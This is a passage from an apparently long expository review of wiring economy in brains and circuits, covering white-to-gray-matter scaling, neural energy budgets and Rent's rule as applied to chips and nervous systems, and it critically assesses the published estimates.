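Other measurements are broadly similar. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* finds that axons and dendrites each fill about a third of gray matter, regardless of brain size. The average lengths and diameters that Lennie (2003) uses for human cortex in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* imply about 54% for the two combined. But *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* quotes 35% for dendrites and 47% for axons, or 82% in total. Part of the disagreement may arise because some anatomists count the swellings where axons form synapses as part of the axon, while Chklovskii and colleagues do not.

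A wire share near 60% is weak evidence that evolution maximised synapses per neuron, because the number of synapses changes little near the maximum. At 50% or 70% wire, a neuron would have only 3 to 4% fewer synapses. Going from 50% to 60% would also make the block 25% larger, which is a lot of extra volume for so small a gain. If evolution had instead maximised synapses per cubic millimetre, the best share under the same equation would be 37.5%.

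Chklovskii and colleagues show that a wire share of 60% also gives the shortest delays when only wire thickness varies. Delays are even less sensitive to the share in this case, and are less than 1% longer at 50% wire. They acknowledge that evolution may have optimised something else and produced the 60% share as a by-product.

### White matter in larger brains

Across mammals, white matter grows faster than gray matter. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) found that white matter volume grows as gray matter volume to the power 1.23. A cortex with ten times as much gray matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

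They explain the exponent with a simple model. If every square centimetre of cortex sends out long fibres with the same total cross-section, the volume of white matter is proportional to the area of the cortex times the average fibre length. With a cortex of constant thickness, the area grows in proportion to the volume of gray matter, and the fibre length grows as its cube root. This gives an exponent of 4/3. In reality, larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, so the area grows more slowly and the predicted exponent drops to about 1.23. (Other researchers have derived the exponent from Rent's rule.)

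*The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) reports a similar exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex of 45 species, but only 1.13 for the cerebellum. Primates seem to have lower exponents than mammals as a whole. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports 1.18 for 18 groups of monkeys and apes, and *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.10 for 14 primate species. The margin of error for this last estimate just includes 1, which would mean proportional growth.

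White matter may not scale by a single law across all mammals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* shows that rodents and primates follow separate curves. Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, conclude from several groups of mammals that white matter volume is not optimised to minimise wiring. They can predict the ratio of white to gray matter without knowing the number of neurons, using the equation that predicts how much the cortex folds. If they are right, the exponent reflects the mechanics of folding more than a principle of minimising wiring.

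Larger brains seem to have trouble keeping distant parts connected. In Ardesch and colleagues' data, white matter makes up 37% of the cerebrum in the galago, a small primate, and 48% in humans. The human cerebrum has about 350 times the volume, so it is about seven times as wide. If each square centimetre of cortex kept the same number of long fibres, with the same thickness and the same reach relative to the brain's width, humans would need seven times as much white matter per square centimetre. The measurements imply that they have only about three times as much, so the number of fibres or their relative length must be lower in humans. If long axons also get thicker in larger brains to limit delays, the decline is steeper.

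The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, shows a similar decline. One square centimetre of its cross-section serves 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, 132 in the chimpanzee and 211 in humans.

Ardesch and colleagues also divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and traced the fibres between them with diffusion MRI. They found 52% of the possible links between regions in the galago, but only 31 to 37% in great apes, including humans. The share of links shorter than a fifth of the brain's length rose from 36% in the galago to 60% in humans. Even with the number of links held equal, signals in larger brains needed more steps to get from one region to another. These results are less secure than the corpus callosum result, because diffusion MRI misses real fibres and shows false ones.

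### What the brain's energy pays for

The human brain accounts for about 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its energy use at rest. Its cells spend this energy mainly through ATP, a molecule they make using glucose and oxygen. Much of the ATP goes to pumping out ions that enter during an impulse or when a synapse opens channels in the receiving cell. Some ions also leak in when a neuron is silent, so maintaining the resting voltage constantly uses energy.

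*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) breaks down energy use separately for gray and white matter. In gray matter, synaptic transmission uses 49% of the energy, resting potentials 20% and action potentials 9%. Calcium activity at the sending side of synapses uses another 8% and recycling the transmitter 4%. The remaining 11% or so goes to housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules. In white matter, resting potentials use 58%, housekeeping 24% and signalling only 18%. Most of the energy that long-distance cables consume therefore goes to keeping them ready for use.

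Jamadar and colleagues estimate that demanding tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. Any energy saved on wiring would therefore have to come mostly from this resting use, which includes the energy neurons need to keep firing.

### Communication and computation

In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, 35 times as much. These figures count the energy the cortex uses as ATP, whereas the familiar figure of 20 watts counts the energy in the glucose used by the whole brain.

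*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary published with the study, explains the distinction. Communication moves information without transforming it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat a neuron as estimating some hidden quantity and encoding the estimate in the intervals between its action potentials. They count action potentials and transmitter release as communication, and the currents these signals cause in the receiving neuron as computation.

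Levy and Calvert use the audit to predict how many synaptic transmissions a neuron should receive for each impulse it fires in order to get the most information per joule. Each extra input adds less information than the one before. If information grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs, for example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 20. But if sending the result takes a lot of energy, gathering many inputs first still yields more information per joule. They arrive at two predictions, 2,000 and 2,500 transmissions per impulse.

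We can check this prediction against anatomy. If neurons fire at similar average rates, each of a neuron's synapses receives about one impulse for every impulse the neuron fires. The number of transmissions per impulse is then the number of synapses times the chance that each one transmits. Lennie uses 17,500 synapses per neuron and a 50% chance, which gives 8,750. Using the 20% chance from Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) instead gives 3,500. The prediction is of the right order of magnitude, but the match is too loose to confirm the ratio of 35.

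That ratio depends heavily on what counts as communication and what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier separated the two within a neuron and attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1.

Other energy budgets show how much the definition alone can change the result. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) adds up the ion flows in rat cortex, assuming that each neuron fires 4 impulses per second. Lennie started from the measured glucose use of human cortex and subtracted the energy used for resting potentials and housekeeping. The remaining energy could support an average of only 0.16 impulses per second per neuron. The table regroups these two budgets and Jamadar and colleagues' budget for gray matter, leaving out housekeeping.

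| What counts as communication | Share in Howarth and colleagues | Share in Jamadar and colleagues | Share in Lennie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Action potentials, transmitter release and recycling | 30% | 23% | 12% |
| All of these and resting potentials | 50% | 46% | 87% |
| All of these and synaptic currents in dendrites | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Levy and Calvert's figures correspond to a 97% share for communication. None of the three budgets comes close to that unless the currents in dendrites also count as communication. There is a case for this, since Chklovskii and Stevens count dendrites as wire. One could equally count transmitter release as computation, because the chance of release helps determine the strength of a connection.

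We could also divide the energy by location and count everything in the dendrites and cell body as computation, including their resting potentials. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* attributes about 50 to 60% of the energy to dendrites and cell bodies and 18 to 40% to axons. Computation would then use at least as much energy as communication.

The budgets differ most in the energy they assign to resting potentials. A neuron uses energy to maintain its resting potential whether it fires or not, so this use dominates Lennie's budget, where neurons rarely fire. Early budgets, including his, assumed from work on the squid's giant axon that an impulse lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In the mammalian cortical neurons that Howarth and colleagues cite, it lets in only 1.24 times the minimum. Correcting for this lowers the 87% in Lennie's column to about 82%.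 Future corrections could raise the figure, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that researchers have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold the transmitter.

The table covers only gray matter. White matter has almost no synapses, so nearly all the energy it uses for signalling goes to communication. Suppose white matter used as much energy as the cortex's gray matter, which is an overestimate. Leaving out housekeeping again, the ratio of communication to computation would rise to about 2.4 to 1 with Jamadar and colleagues' budget and 18 to 1 with Lennie's.

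The rest of the gap from 18 to 35 comes mainly from Levy and Calvert's lower estimate for computation. At about 50 kilojoules per mole of ATP, Lennie's budget comes to 4.7 watts for the gray matter of the cortex. About 0.3 watts of this goes to synaptic currents, three times Levy and Calvert's figure for computation. Because computation is a small part of either budget, a difference of 0.2 watts changes the ratio threefold. Communication plausibly uses more energy than computation in the human cortex if resting potentials count as communication, but the evidence fits a ratio of 3 about as well as one of 35.

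### Energy in larger brains

Longer wires also make each neuron use more energy. Lennie estimates that an impulse uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, and that maintaining the resting potential uses 2.6 times as much. Yet *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans.

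If both are right, human neurons have to fire less often. In Lennie's energy budget, only about 1 in 312 cortical neurons could send a strong signal (10 impulses in 200 milliseconds) at any one time. Even when he chose values that all make impulses use less energy, the average stayed below one impulse per second. Quanta Magazine gives a much higher average, 4 per second, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

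The most connected regions, called hubs, also use more energy. Jamadar and colleagues report that hubs spend 72% of their energy on synaptic transmission and action potentials, compared with 68% elsewhere. Hubs that connect different networks use more glucose than hubs that mostly connect regions within their own network.

Wack (2026) proposes that the growth of white matter creates a "geometric cost trap" for large brains, which humans partly escape because their neurons use less energy. The idea rests on a rule relating the number of ion channels to the volume of cortex. The rule holds in nine of ten mammal species, but human neurons have fewer channels than it predicts. Wack infers that the saved energy goes to long-range connections, though channel counts don't measure where it goes. The trap may also be mild in primates. With Ardesch and colleagues' exponent of 1.10, ten times as much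 gray matter needs only about 13 times as much white matter.

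## Rent's rule: how connections grow with circuit size

When engineers combine small circuits into a larger one, some of the wires that used to leave the small circuits now end inside the large one. The rest still have to leave it. Rent's rule describes how many are left:

T = k × G^p

Here G is the number of logic gates in a block, and T is the number of connections between the block and everything outside it. The constant k is the average number of connections per gate, since T = k when G = 1. The Rent exponent p lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast the connections grow. Doubling the number of gates doubles the number of external connections at p = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.52 at p = 0.6. With k = 4, a block of a million gates has about 16,000 external connections at p = 0.6 and about 126,000 at p = 0.75.

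The rule goes back to two internal memoranda that E. F. Rent wrote at IBM in November and December 1960. The first, which an IEEE magazine reprinted in 2010 as Rent's *Memorandum to: File*, concerns the ratio of logic circuits to pins. Rent studied the IBM 1401 and 1410, two computers built from separate transistors on small plug-in cards. He counted the circuits and signal pins, leaving out unused circuits and pins that only passed signals through. He plotted one count against the other on logarithmic paper, where a power law appears as a straight line, and drew the line by hand.

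Lanzerotti, Fiorenza and Rand published both memoranda in *Microminiature packaging and integrated circuitry* (2005) and calculated from the slope of the line that the number of pins grew as the number of circuits to the power 0.67, with k at about 4.3. Rent noted that the points for the 1401 were "quite scattered". The rule became widely known only in 1971, when Landman and Russo, also at IBM, published *On a Pin Versus Block Relationship for Partitions of Logic Graphs*. Their four designs had exponents between 0.57 and 0.75.

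### Measuring the exponent

One circuit is enough to measure p, because it contains blocks of many sizes. A program splits the circuit into two halves with about the same number of gates, cutting as few wires as it can. It then splits each half the same way until the blocks are very small, and records G and T for every block. Taking logarithms turns the rule into log T = log k + p × log G, so p is the slope of the straight line that best fits log T against log G. For example, if blocks of 1,000 gates have 250 external connections on average and blocks of 10,000 gates have 1,000, then p is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.60.

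Cheng, Kahng and Liu, in *Interconnect Implications of Growth-Based Structural Models for VLSI Circuits*, measured 21 industrial circuits with 4,670 to 282,979 cells. (A cell is a ready-made gate or small group of gates.) The exponents ranged from 0.36 to 0.73, with a median of 0.58.

The straight line fails for the largest blocks, which have fewer external connections than the rule predicts. Landman and Russo called this range Region II. *Information flow and interconnections in computing* (Ozaktas, 2004) gives two reasons for such breaks. One is that large blocks are often complete units. A whole processor mainly exchanges instructions and data with memory, however many wires run between its own parts. The other is that the number of pins is limited. If the 80 billion transistors of an H100 formed 20 billion gates, the rule with k = 4 and p = 0.60 would predict about 6 million external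 connections, while chip packages have thousands. Designers can use fewer pins by reusing wires, such as by sending 64 bits over 8 wires in eight steps. Ozaktas points out that this saves wires but takes more time, so a block with few pins may still have a lot to communicate.

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, attribute Region II to boundary effects. A block that makes up half the circuit has only the other half to connect to. Stroobandt (1999), in *On an efficient method for estimating the interconnection complexity of designs*, found that the fit also fails for very small blocks.

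Leaving out the blocks that do not fit makes the rule look more exact than it is. Cheng and colleagues dropped the top three levels of splitting and, where necessary, more large blocks until the rest lay close to a line. They also tried models in which a circuit grows one gate at a time and each new gate connects to earlier ones. These models do not assume Rent's rule, but Cheng and colleagues consider them equally plausible descriptions of the same circuits. The power law summarizes real circuits well over a limited range of sizes, but the data do not favor it over these other models.

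The method itself also introduces errors. In a flat square grid where each node connects to its four neighbours, the number of links leaving a block grows with its perimeter, so p should be exactly 1/2. Papadopoulos, Blinder and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints*, got 0.44 when they repeatedly split such a grid.

Another way to measure p is to draw boxes of random size on the finished layout and count the gates inside each box and the wires that cross its edge. This gives the physical Rent exponent, while splitting the list of connections gives the topological one. For a small benchmark chip with 440 nodes, Bassett and colleagues found a topological exponent of 0.73 and a physical exponent of 0.90. Exponents from placed circuits are generally larger, according to *Placement Rent Exponent Calculation Methods, Temporal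 Behaviour and FPGA Architecture*. This makes sense, since a splitting program can choose which gates to group together, while a box includes whatever lies inside it.

### Memory, processors and high-performance logic

Simple circuits show what the exponent p means. A shift register is a chain in which each stage passes its value to the next. A stretch of any length has the same few connections at its ends, so p = 0. A flat grid has p = 1/2 and a three-dimensional grid has p = 2/3. If gates connect at random, regardless of distance, p = 1. The University of Cambridge's *Rent's Rule Estimate of Wire Length* puts p between about 0.5 and 0.7 for most real subsystems.

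Lanzerotti and colleagues list values from a 1990 textbook for several kinds of hardware. The last column applies them to a block of a million gates.

| Type of circuit | k | p | External connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static memory | 6 | 0.12 | about 31 |
| Microprocessors | 0.82 | 0.45 | about 410 |
| Gate arrays (standard grids of gates, wired to order) | 1.9 | 0.50 | 1,900 |
| Chips and modules of high-performance computers | 1.4 | 0.63 | about 8,400 |

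Memory has a low exponent because a processor selects a memory cell by sending its address as a binary number. Twenty address wires are enough for about a million cells, and 21 are enough for about two million, so doubling the memory adds only one wire.

These values come from the pin counts of whole chips. A finished microprocessor is a complete unit with relatively few pins, so 0.45 probably understates the complexity of its internal wiring. Other values for microprocessors in the same list range from 0.36 to 0.80. Even within a single processor, IBM's POWER4 from 2001, the exponent for control logic varied from 0.30 in the instruction decode unit to 0.69 in the instruction fetch unit. An exponent therefore means little unless we know how it was measured and which part of the chip it describes.

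### Why circuits follow the rule

Wilm Donath, a researcher at IBM, showed in 1970 that the rule follows from the hierarchical way in which engineers design computers. They divide a machine into units and repeatedly divide those into smaller units. Suppose that two blocks with 100 external connections each combine into one. If 24 wires run between the two blocks, these wires account for 48 of the 200 connections and leave 152. T grows by a factor of 1.52 while G doubles. If the same share of connections becomes internal at every level, T grows by the same factor with every doubling of G, which is Rent's rule with p = 0.6. Such a circuit is self-similar, meaning that its connections have the same pattern at every scale.

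Christie and Stroobandt (2000), in *The Interpretation and Application of Rent's Rule*, derive the same formula from the placement of gates. A block of G gates with T external connections has T/G of them per gate. Now suppose we move the block's boundary outwards to include a few more gates, ΔG. If the gates lay in random positions, each new gate would add T/G connections on average, and T would grow in proportion to G. A good layout puts connected gates close together, so some of the new gates' wires lead back into the block. The increase is then smaller by a factor p:

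ΔT = p × (T/G) × ΔG

If p is the same throughout the circuit, the solution is T = k × G^p. In this derivation, p measures how well the layout keeps connected gates together, and a lower value is better.

The two explanations are compatible, because the design limits what placement can achieve. Ozaktas argues that every circuit has a smallest possible exponent, although there may be no efficient way to find the layout that reaches it. Bassett and colleagues changed this limit by rewiring their benchmark chip. Random rewiring raised the topological exponent from 0.73 to 0.81, and rewiring to save as much wire as possible lowered it to 0.46. (A large random network would have an exponent near 1, so the estimates for such a small circuit are probably too low.)

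According to Ozaktas, the limit ultimately depends on the problem the circuit solves. In sorting, for example, any item may have to move to any position, so a lot of information has to cross the machine, and the exponent is close to 1. He translates the exponent into a number of dimensions n, using p = 1 − 1/n. A circuit with p = 0.75 is like a four-dimensional grid. Engineers have to fit it into a two-dimensional chip, or at best a three-dimensional block, so some gates that would be neighbours in four dimensions end up far apart.

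### From the exponent to wire length

We can derive how wire length grows by counting how many wires cross lines drawn over the chip. Suppose G gates sit one spacing apart in a square, so the square is G^(1/2) spacings wide. We draw a line across the whole square between every two neighbouring rows and every two neighbouring columns. Chip wires run parallel to the sides, so a wire's length in spacings is the number of lines it crosses. The total wire length is therefore the total number of crossings.

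A line near the middle divides the circuit into two large blocks, so by Rent's rule the number of wires that cross it is proportional to G^p. There are about 2 × G^(1/2) lines, which makes the total length proportional to G^(p + 1/2). The number of wires is proportional to G, so the mean length grows as

G^(p − 1/2)

This holds only for p above 1/2. Even if every gate connects only to its neighbours, about G^(1/2) wires cross each line, because that is how many gates lie along it. For p below 1/2, G^(1/2) is larger than G^p, and the mean length stays roughly constant as the circuit grows.

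In a cube, planes replace lines. The cube is G^(1/3) spacings wide, so the total length grows as G^(p + 1/3) and the mean length as G^(p − 2/3). Each plane has about G^(2/3) gates beside it, so the mean length grows with circuit size only when p is above 2/3. The table shows how much longer the mean wire gets when a circuit grows a hundredfold.

| Rent exponent | Flat layout | Cube |
|---|---|---|
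| 0.45 | no growth | no growth |
| 0.60 | 1.6 times | no growth |
| 0.75 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 (random connections) | 10 times | 4.6 times |

Of the 21 circuits that Cheng and colleagues measured, 18 had a Rent exponent above 1/2, but only 2 had one above 2/3. In most of these circuits, wires would therefore get longer as the circuit grew on a flat chip, but not in a cube.

The table assumes that the spacing between gates stays fixed. If the wires already fill the available layers of metal, longer wires push the gates apart. By Ozaktas's formulas, the flat circuit with p = 0.75 would then need 10 times as much area per gate, and its mean wire would be 10 times as long instead of 3.2 times. Chip makers can avoid some of this spreading by adding layers of metal. Beams of light used in place of wires would take up space too. They can pass through each other, but because of diffraction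 they need at least as much total volume as solid wires about one wavelength thick.

In *Placement and Average Interconnection Lengths of Computer Logic* (1979), Donath estimated the mean wire length itself rather than only its growth rate. He imagined dividing the chip and its circuit into quarters, then dividing each quarter into quarters, and so on. Rent's rule gives the number of wires between the blocks at each level. One level up, there are a quarter as many blocks, each block has 4^p times as many external connections, and the wires between blocks are twice as long. At p = 0.75, each level therefore has 29% fewer wires than the level below but 41% more total wire length. A circuit of about a million gates has ten such levels. The top three contain only about 6% of the wires but two thirds of the wire length. Donath's estimates tend to be too high because he assumed that the gates have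 random positions within each quarter.

Davis, De and Meindl (1998), in *A Stochastic Wire-Length Distribution for Gigascale Integration*, derived the number of wires of every length ℓ. They multiplied the number of pairs of gates at distance ℓ by the expected number of wires between such a pair. To find the second number, they considered three blocks: a single gate, all the gates closer to it than ℓ, and the gates at distance ℓ. Rent's rule gives the number of external connections for each block and for their combinations. Adding and subtracting these numbers leaves the wires that run directly from the single gate to the gates at distance ℓ. For wires much shorter than the width of the chip, the result is

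number of wires of length ℓ ∝ ℓ^(2p − 3)

At p = 0.75, wires 100 spacings long are 1,000 times rarer than wires one spacing long. This decline is much slower than the exponential one Ahn, Kim and Jeong found between the worm's neurons. Ozaktas notes that with an exponential decline, connections effectively stay within a fixed neighbourhood, so their mean length would not grow with network size.

Lanzerotti and colleagues tested the Davis model on 100 blocks of control logic in the POWER4. With conventional Rent exponents, the model predicted 58% less wire than the blocks had. They then counted connections in a way they consider closer to Rent's memoranda, which includes the connections inside each block. The exponents rose to about 1, and the model predicted 30% too much wire. The smaller error does not show that the new exponents measure the wiring's complexity better. In almost any circuit,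 the total number of gate inputs and outputs grows in proportion to the number of gates, so the new count gives an exponent near 1 regardless of which gates connect to which.

### What a third dimension saves

For circuits with p above 2/3, arranging the gates in a cube instead of a square shortens the mean wire by a factor of about G^(1/6), which is 10 for a million gates and 32 for a billion. But the cube needs 100 layers for a million gates and 1,000 for a billion. With only two layers, each layer has half the area of the flat chip and is 29% narrower, so long wires get at most about 29% shorter.

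In practice, the saving can be smaller still. In *CU-3D*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used design software to lay out the same circuits on one flat die (a single piece of silicon) and on two dies bonded face to face. In five comparisons, each die of the stack covered 36 to 40% less area than the flat version, and power fell by 5 to 15%. Total wire length fell by 11% in one design but rose by 4 to 15% in two others.

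A likely reason is that signals can pass between the dies only at certain bonding sites, which data, clock and power connections must share, so a wire may have to detour to reach a free one. The results come from complete layouts for a model technology, not from manufactured chips. They do not contradict the scaling argument, which applies to a full cube. With only two layers, the saving is small enough for detours to cancel it.

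### How designers use the rule

Rent's rule is most useful before a layout exists, when designers must estimate how many pins, how much area and how many layers of metal a chip will need. Büyükşahin and Najm, in *High-Level Power Estimation with Interconnect Effects*, use it to include the wires in early estimates of a chip's power. Makers of FPGAs, chips whose logic and connections the buyer can configure after manufacture, use it to decide how much wiring to provide for circuits that have not been designed yet.

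More recently, researchers have used Rent's rule to generate artificial circuits. Companies rarely share their designs, so researchers have few realistic examples for testing layout software or training machine-learning models. *ArtNet* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) extracts a real design's Rent exponent, the block size at which Region II begins and several other properties, then generates a new circuit with similar values. In the best case, artificial circuits a tenth the size of the original matched its power per unit area and clock period to within about 2%.

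Predicting the wiring of a particular chip is harder. Christie (2000) warns in *Rent exponent prediction methods* that small errors in p matter a great deal because p is an exponent. For a million gates, an error of 0.05 in p doubles or halves both the predicted number of external connections and the mean wire length predicted by the growth formula for flat layouts.

Even with a correct estimate of mean wire length, a designer does not know which wires will be long, and a chip's speed depends on its slowest paths. Manohararajah and Chiu, in *Difficulty of Predicting Interconnect Delay in a Timing Driven FPGA CAD Flow*, studied 50 industrial circuits and found that the results of placement software were too random for wire delays to be predicted accurately. Louis Scheffer, who worked on chip-design software before mapping the fly's brain, has observed that industry makes little use of such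 predictions. Designers who need the length of a particular wire can run the placement software and measure it.

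## Rent's rule measured in nervous systems

If brains and chips are organised in similar ways, Rent's rule should hold in both. Bassett and colleagues tested this by applying circuit designers' methods to three networks from nervous systems and one from a chip. All four followed power laws with similar exponents, and the researchers concluded that brains and computers have converged on a common design. The measured exponents are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem.

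### Four networks and two exponents

The chip was the 440-gate benchmark circuit from the previous section. The worm network had 277 *C. elegans* neurons, linked wherever a chemical or electrical synapse joins two of them. The other two networks came from human brain scans, and each unit was a region containing millions of neurons.

For the first human network, Bassett and colleagues used ordinary MRI scans of 259 healthy people. These scans show the volume of gray matter in each of 104 regions but do not trace fibres. They linked two regions if their volumes varied together from person to person after adjusting for the other regions, reasoning that connected regions help each other grow. Comparisons with known fibre tracts give some support to inferring connections this way, but Bassett and colleagues call the inference "somewhat conjectural". The second human network came from more direct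 evidence, a form of diffusion MRI that traced probable fibre bundles between 1,000 regions in five people.

They found each network's topological exponent by repeatedly splitting the network, and its physical exponent from 5,000 random boxes, excluding any that held at least half of the units.

| Network | Units | Topological exponent | Physical exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 440 gates | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
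| Worm | 277 neurons | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |
| Human, MRI | 104 regions | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |
| Human, diffusion imaging | 1,000 regions | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.01 |

In theory, the best possible layout of these networks would have a physical exponent equal to the topological one, so the gap between the two measures how well a network fits into space. The worm and the human diffusion network have almost no gap, while the chip has the largest. But the chip was a single benchmark circuit, and Bassett and colleagues placed its gates with a simulated-annealing program rather than taking their positions from a manufactured chip. The comparison therefore does not show that evolution is better at layout than engineers are.

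A small gap also doesn't mean that the wiring is as short as possible. The exponent p describes how fast the number of crossing links grows with the size of the box, not how many there are. If a poor layout doubled the crossings for boxes of every size, k would double and p would stay the same. Kaiser and Hilgetag's program found a layout with 48% less wire for a worm network that also had 277 neurons.

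### More than three dimensions

Bassett and colleagues converted each topological exponent, p, into a number of dimensions, D, with the formula Ozaktas uses, p = 1 − 1/D. The formula follows from the shape of a grid. In D dimensions, a block of G units is G^(1/D) units wide, so each of its faces has G^(1−1/D) units, and links leave the block only through its faces. D is 3.8 for the chip and between 4.1 and 4.5 for the nervous systems. All four values exceed the three dimensions of physical space, so some wires have to be long.

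Small errors in the exponent become larger errors in D, though. An exponent of 0.70 gives a D of 3.3, and one of 0.80 gives 5. Bassett and colleagues report margins of error for D that include 3 in all three nervous systems, but their margins for the exponents stay just above 2/3, the value for three dimensions.

The choice of method matters about as much. Partzsch and Schüffny (2009), in *On the routing complexity of neural network models*, measured a worm network with the same number of neurons and got an exponent of 0.83 instead of 0.77, which would raise D from 4.4 to 5.8. They used a splitting method that should give the lowest possible exponent, so less careful splitting probably doesn't explain the difference. The two teams may have fitted their lines to different ranges of block size. In Partzsch and Schüffny's data, the growth in connections already slowed at about 30 neurons, leaving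 a very short range for fitting a power law.

In small networks, it is also hard to distinguish a high exponent from that of a random network. When Bassett and colleagues rewired their four networks at random, the topological exponents rose only to between 0.79 and 0.86, well short of the 1 expected for a large random network. The worm's exponent rose from 0.77 to 0.79, a difference well within the margin of error, and the margins overlap for the other three networks too. With this method, almost any network of this size that is more complex than a three-dimensional grid but less complex than a random network would score between about 0.67 and 0.86, so it is not very surprising that the four real networks all fell between 0.73 and 0.78.

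All four real networks, however, split into modules more clearly than random networks do, and those modules split again into smaller ones. The chip and the worm had four levels of modules, the human diffusion network had three, and the MRI network had two. The physical exponents also distinguish real networks from random ones better. In the human diffusion network, random rewiring raised the physical exponent from 0.78 to 0.93.

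### What shorter wiring would change

Like Kaiser and Hilgetag, Bassett and colleagues then left every unit in place and replaced the links with the shortest ones that still kept the network connected. The table gives mean link lengths as multiples of the spacing between units.

| Network | Real length | Random length | Shortest length | Topological exponent, real → shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
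| Chip | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Worm | 53 | 88 | 1.3 | 0.77 → 0.43 |
| Human, MRI | 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 0.75 → 0.59 |
| Human, diffusion imaging | 4.6 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.78 → 0.57 |

(Bassett and colleagues attribute the worm's high values to links that run the length of its body.)

All four real networks use less wire than random ones and more than they need to. Bassett and colleagues propose that natural selection favored a more complex network despite the extra wire. They expect such a network to have greater "logical capacity", because high-performance computers have higher Rent exponents than simple memory chips.

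The drop in the exponent does not support this explanation, because the method makes a drop almost inevitable. Linking units to their nearest neighbours produces something like a grid, which has an exponent of 1/2 or 2/3, so the exponent of any network that starts higher will fall towards that value. The experiment confirms that a high exponent requires more wire. To show that selection favoured a high exponent, researchers would also have to show that a nervous system with a lower one works less well.

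A higher Rent exponent need not mean a better brain, though there is little evidence on this point. *Altered brain-wide auditory networks in a zebrafish model of fragile X syndrome* compared normal zebrafish larvae with larvae that lack a gene involved in fragile X syndrome, a genetic cause of intellectual disability. The larvae without the gene had the higher exponent at three of the four quieter sound levels. The links in that study join parts of the brain that are active together, so they are not anatomical connections.

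In the MRI network, the shortest wiring cut the mean link length by 38% but raised the physical exponent from 0.83 to 0.93, although a more economical layout should have lowered it. Bassett and colleagues note that rewiring disrupted the power law in this network. If so, the 0.93 means little, and the physical exponent is a guide to economy only where the power law holds.

### Predicting white matter from one species

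The most striking result in the paper is a prediction about other mammals. Bassett and colleagues used the human Rent exponent to derive how fast white matter grows relative to gray matter, in three steps:

1. The number of processing units is proportional to the volume of gray matter, V_g.
2. The number of long connections is proportional to the cross-section of the white matter. For a roughly spherical brain, this grows as V_w^(2/3), where V_w is the volume of white matter.
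3. By Rent's rule, the number of connections grows as the number of units to the power p, so V_w^(2/3) is proportional to V_g^p.

Solving for V_w gives

V_w ∝ V_g^(3p/2)

The physical exponent from the MRI network, which does not trace fibres, predicts a white-matter exponent of 1.24, and the one from diffusion imaging predicts 1.17. The MRI prediction is closer to the measured values for mammals that Bassett and colleagues cite, which are 1.22 and 1.24. They suggest that the diffusion prediction is slightly low because diffusion imaging tends to miss long fibres.

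A measurement on one species comes impressively close to predicting a pattern across many, with no adjustable parameter, but the test is not very demanding. The randomly rewired MRI network has a physical exponent of 0.87, which would predict 1.31, not far from the 1.28 that Bush and Allman measured for the neocortex. Zhang and Sejnowski also derived 1.23 from the geometry of the cortex, without using Rent's rule.

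The derivation also assumes that a large brain is a larger piece of the same network, with the same p and the same number of fibres per square centimetre of white matter. Bassett and colleagues checked the exponent only in humans, and note that the MRI method would need scans of more than 200 animals for each additional species. The fit may be worse for primates than for mammals as a whole, since Ardesch and colleagues' white-matter exponent of 1.10 for 14 primate species would imply a p of only 0.73.

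Bassett and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the cerebellum's p from its white-matter exponent. That exponent, 1.13 in Bush and Allman's data, is lower than the neocortex's and implies a p of about 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the neocortex. Bassett's group considers this consistent with a greater logical capacity in the cortex, but had no scans of the cerebellum to measure its p directly.

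### Model networks that outgrow their space

Neuroscientists simulate networks of neurons that send impulses, and engineers build some of these networks into neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. Partzsch and Schüffny used Rent's rule to study whether these models could grow without running out of room for their wiring.

Two models of cortical circuits, in which neurons connect at random within and between groups, had exponents of about 0.97 and 0.98. A layered model of object recognition had 0.92. Models in which each neuron connects to all the neurons around a point, which may be some distance away, had exponents from 0.83 to 0.90.

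These values are far above the 1/2 that a flat chip can support and the 2/3 that a solid block can. If a block in one of the random models becomes 100 times as large, its external connections multiply by about 90. On a flat chip, the block's edge gets only 10 times as long, and in three dimensions its surface gets only 22 times as large. The connections therefore grow more crowded at the boundary, unless wiring takes up a growing share of the space and pushes the neurons apart.

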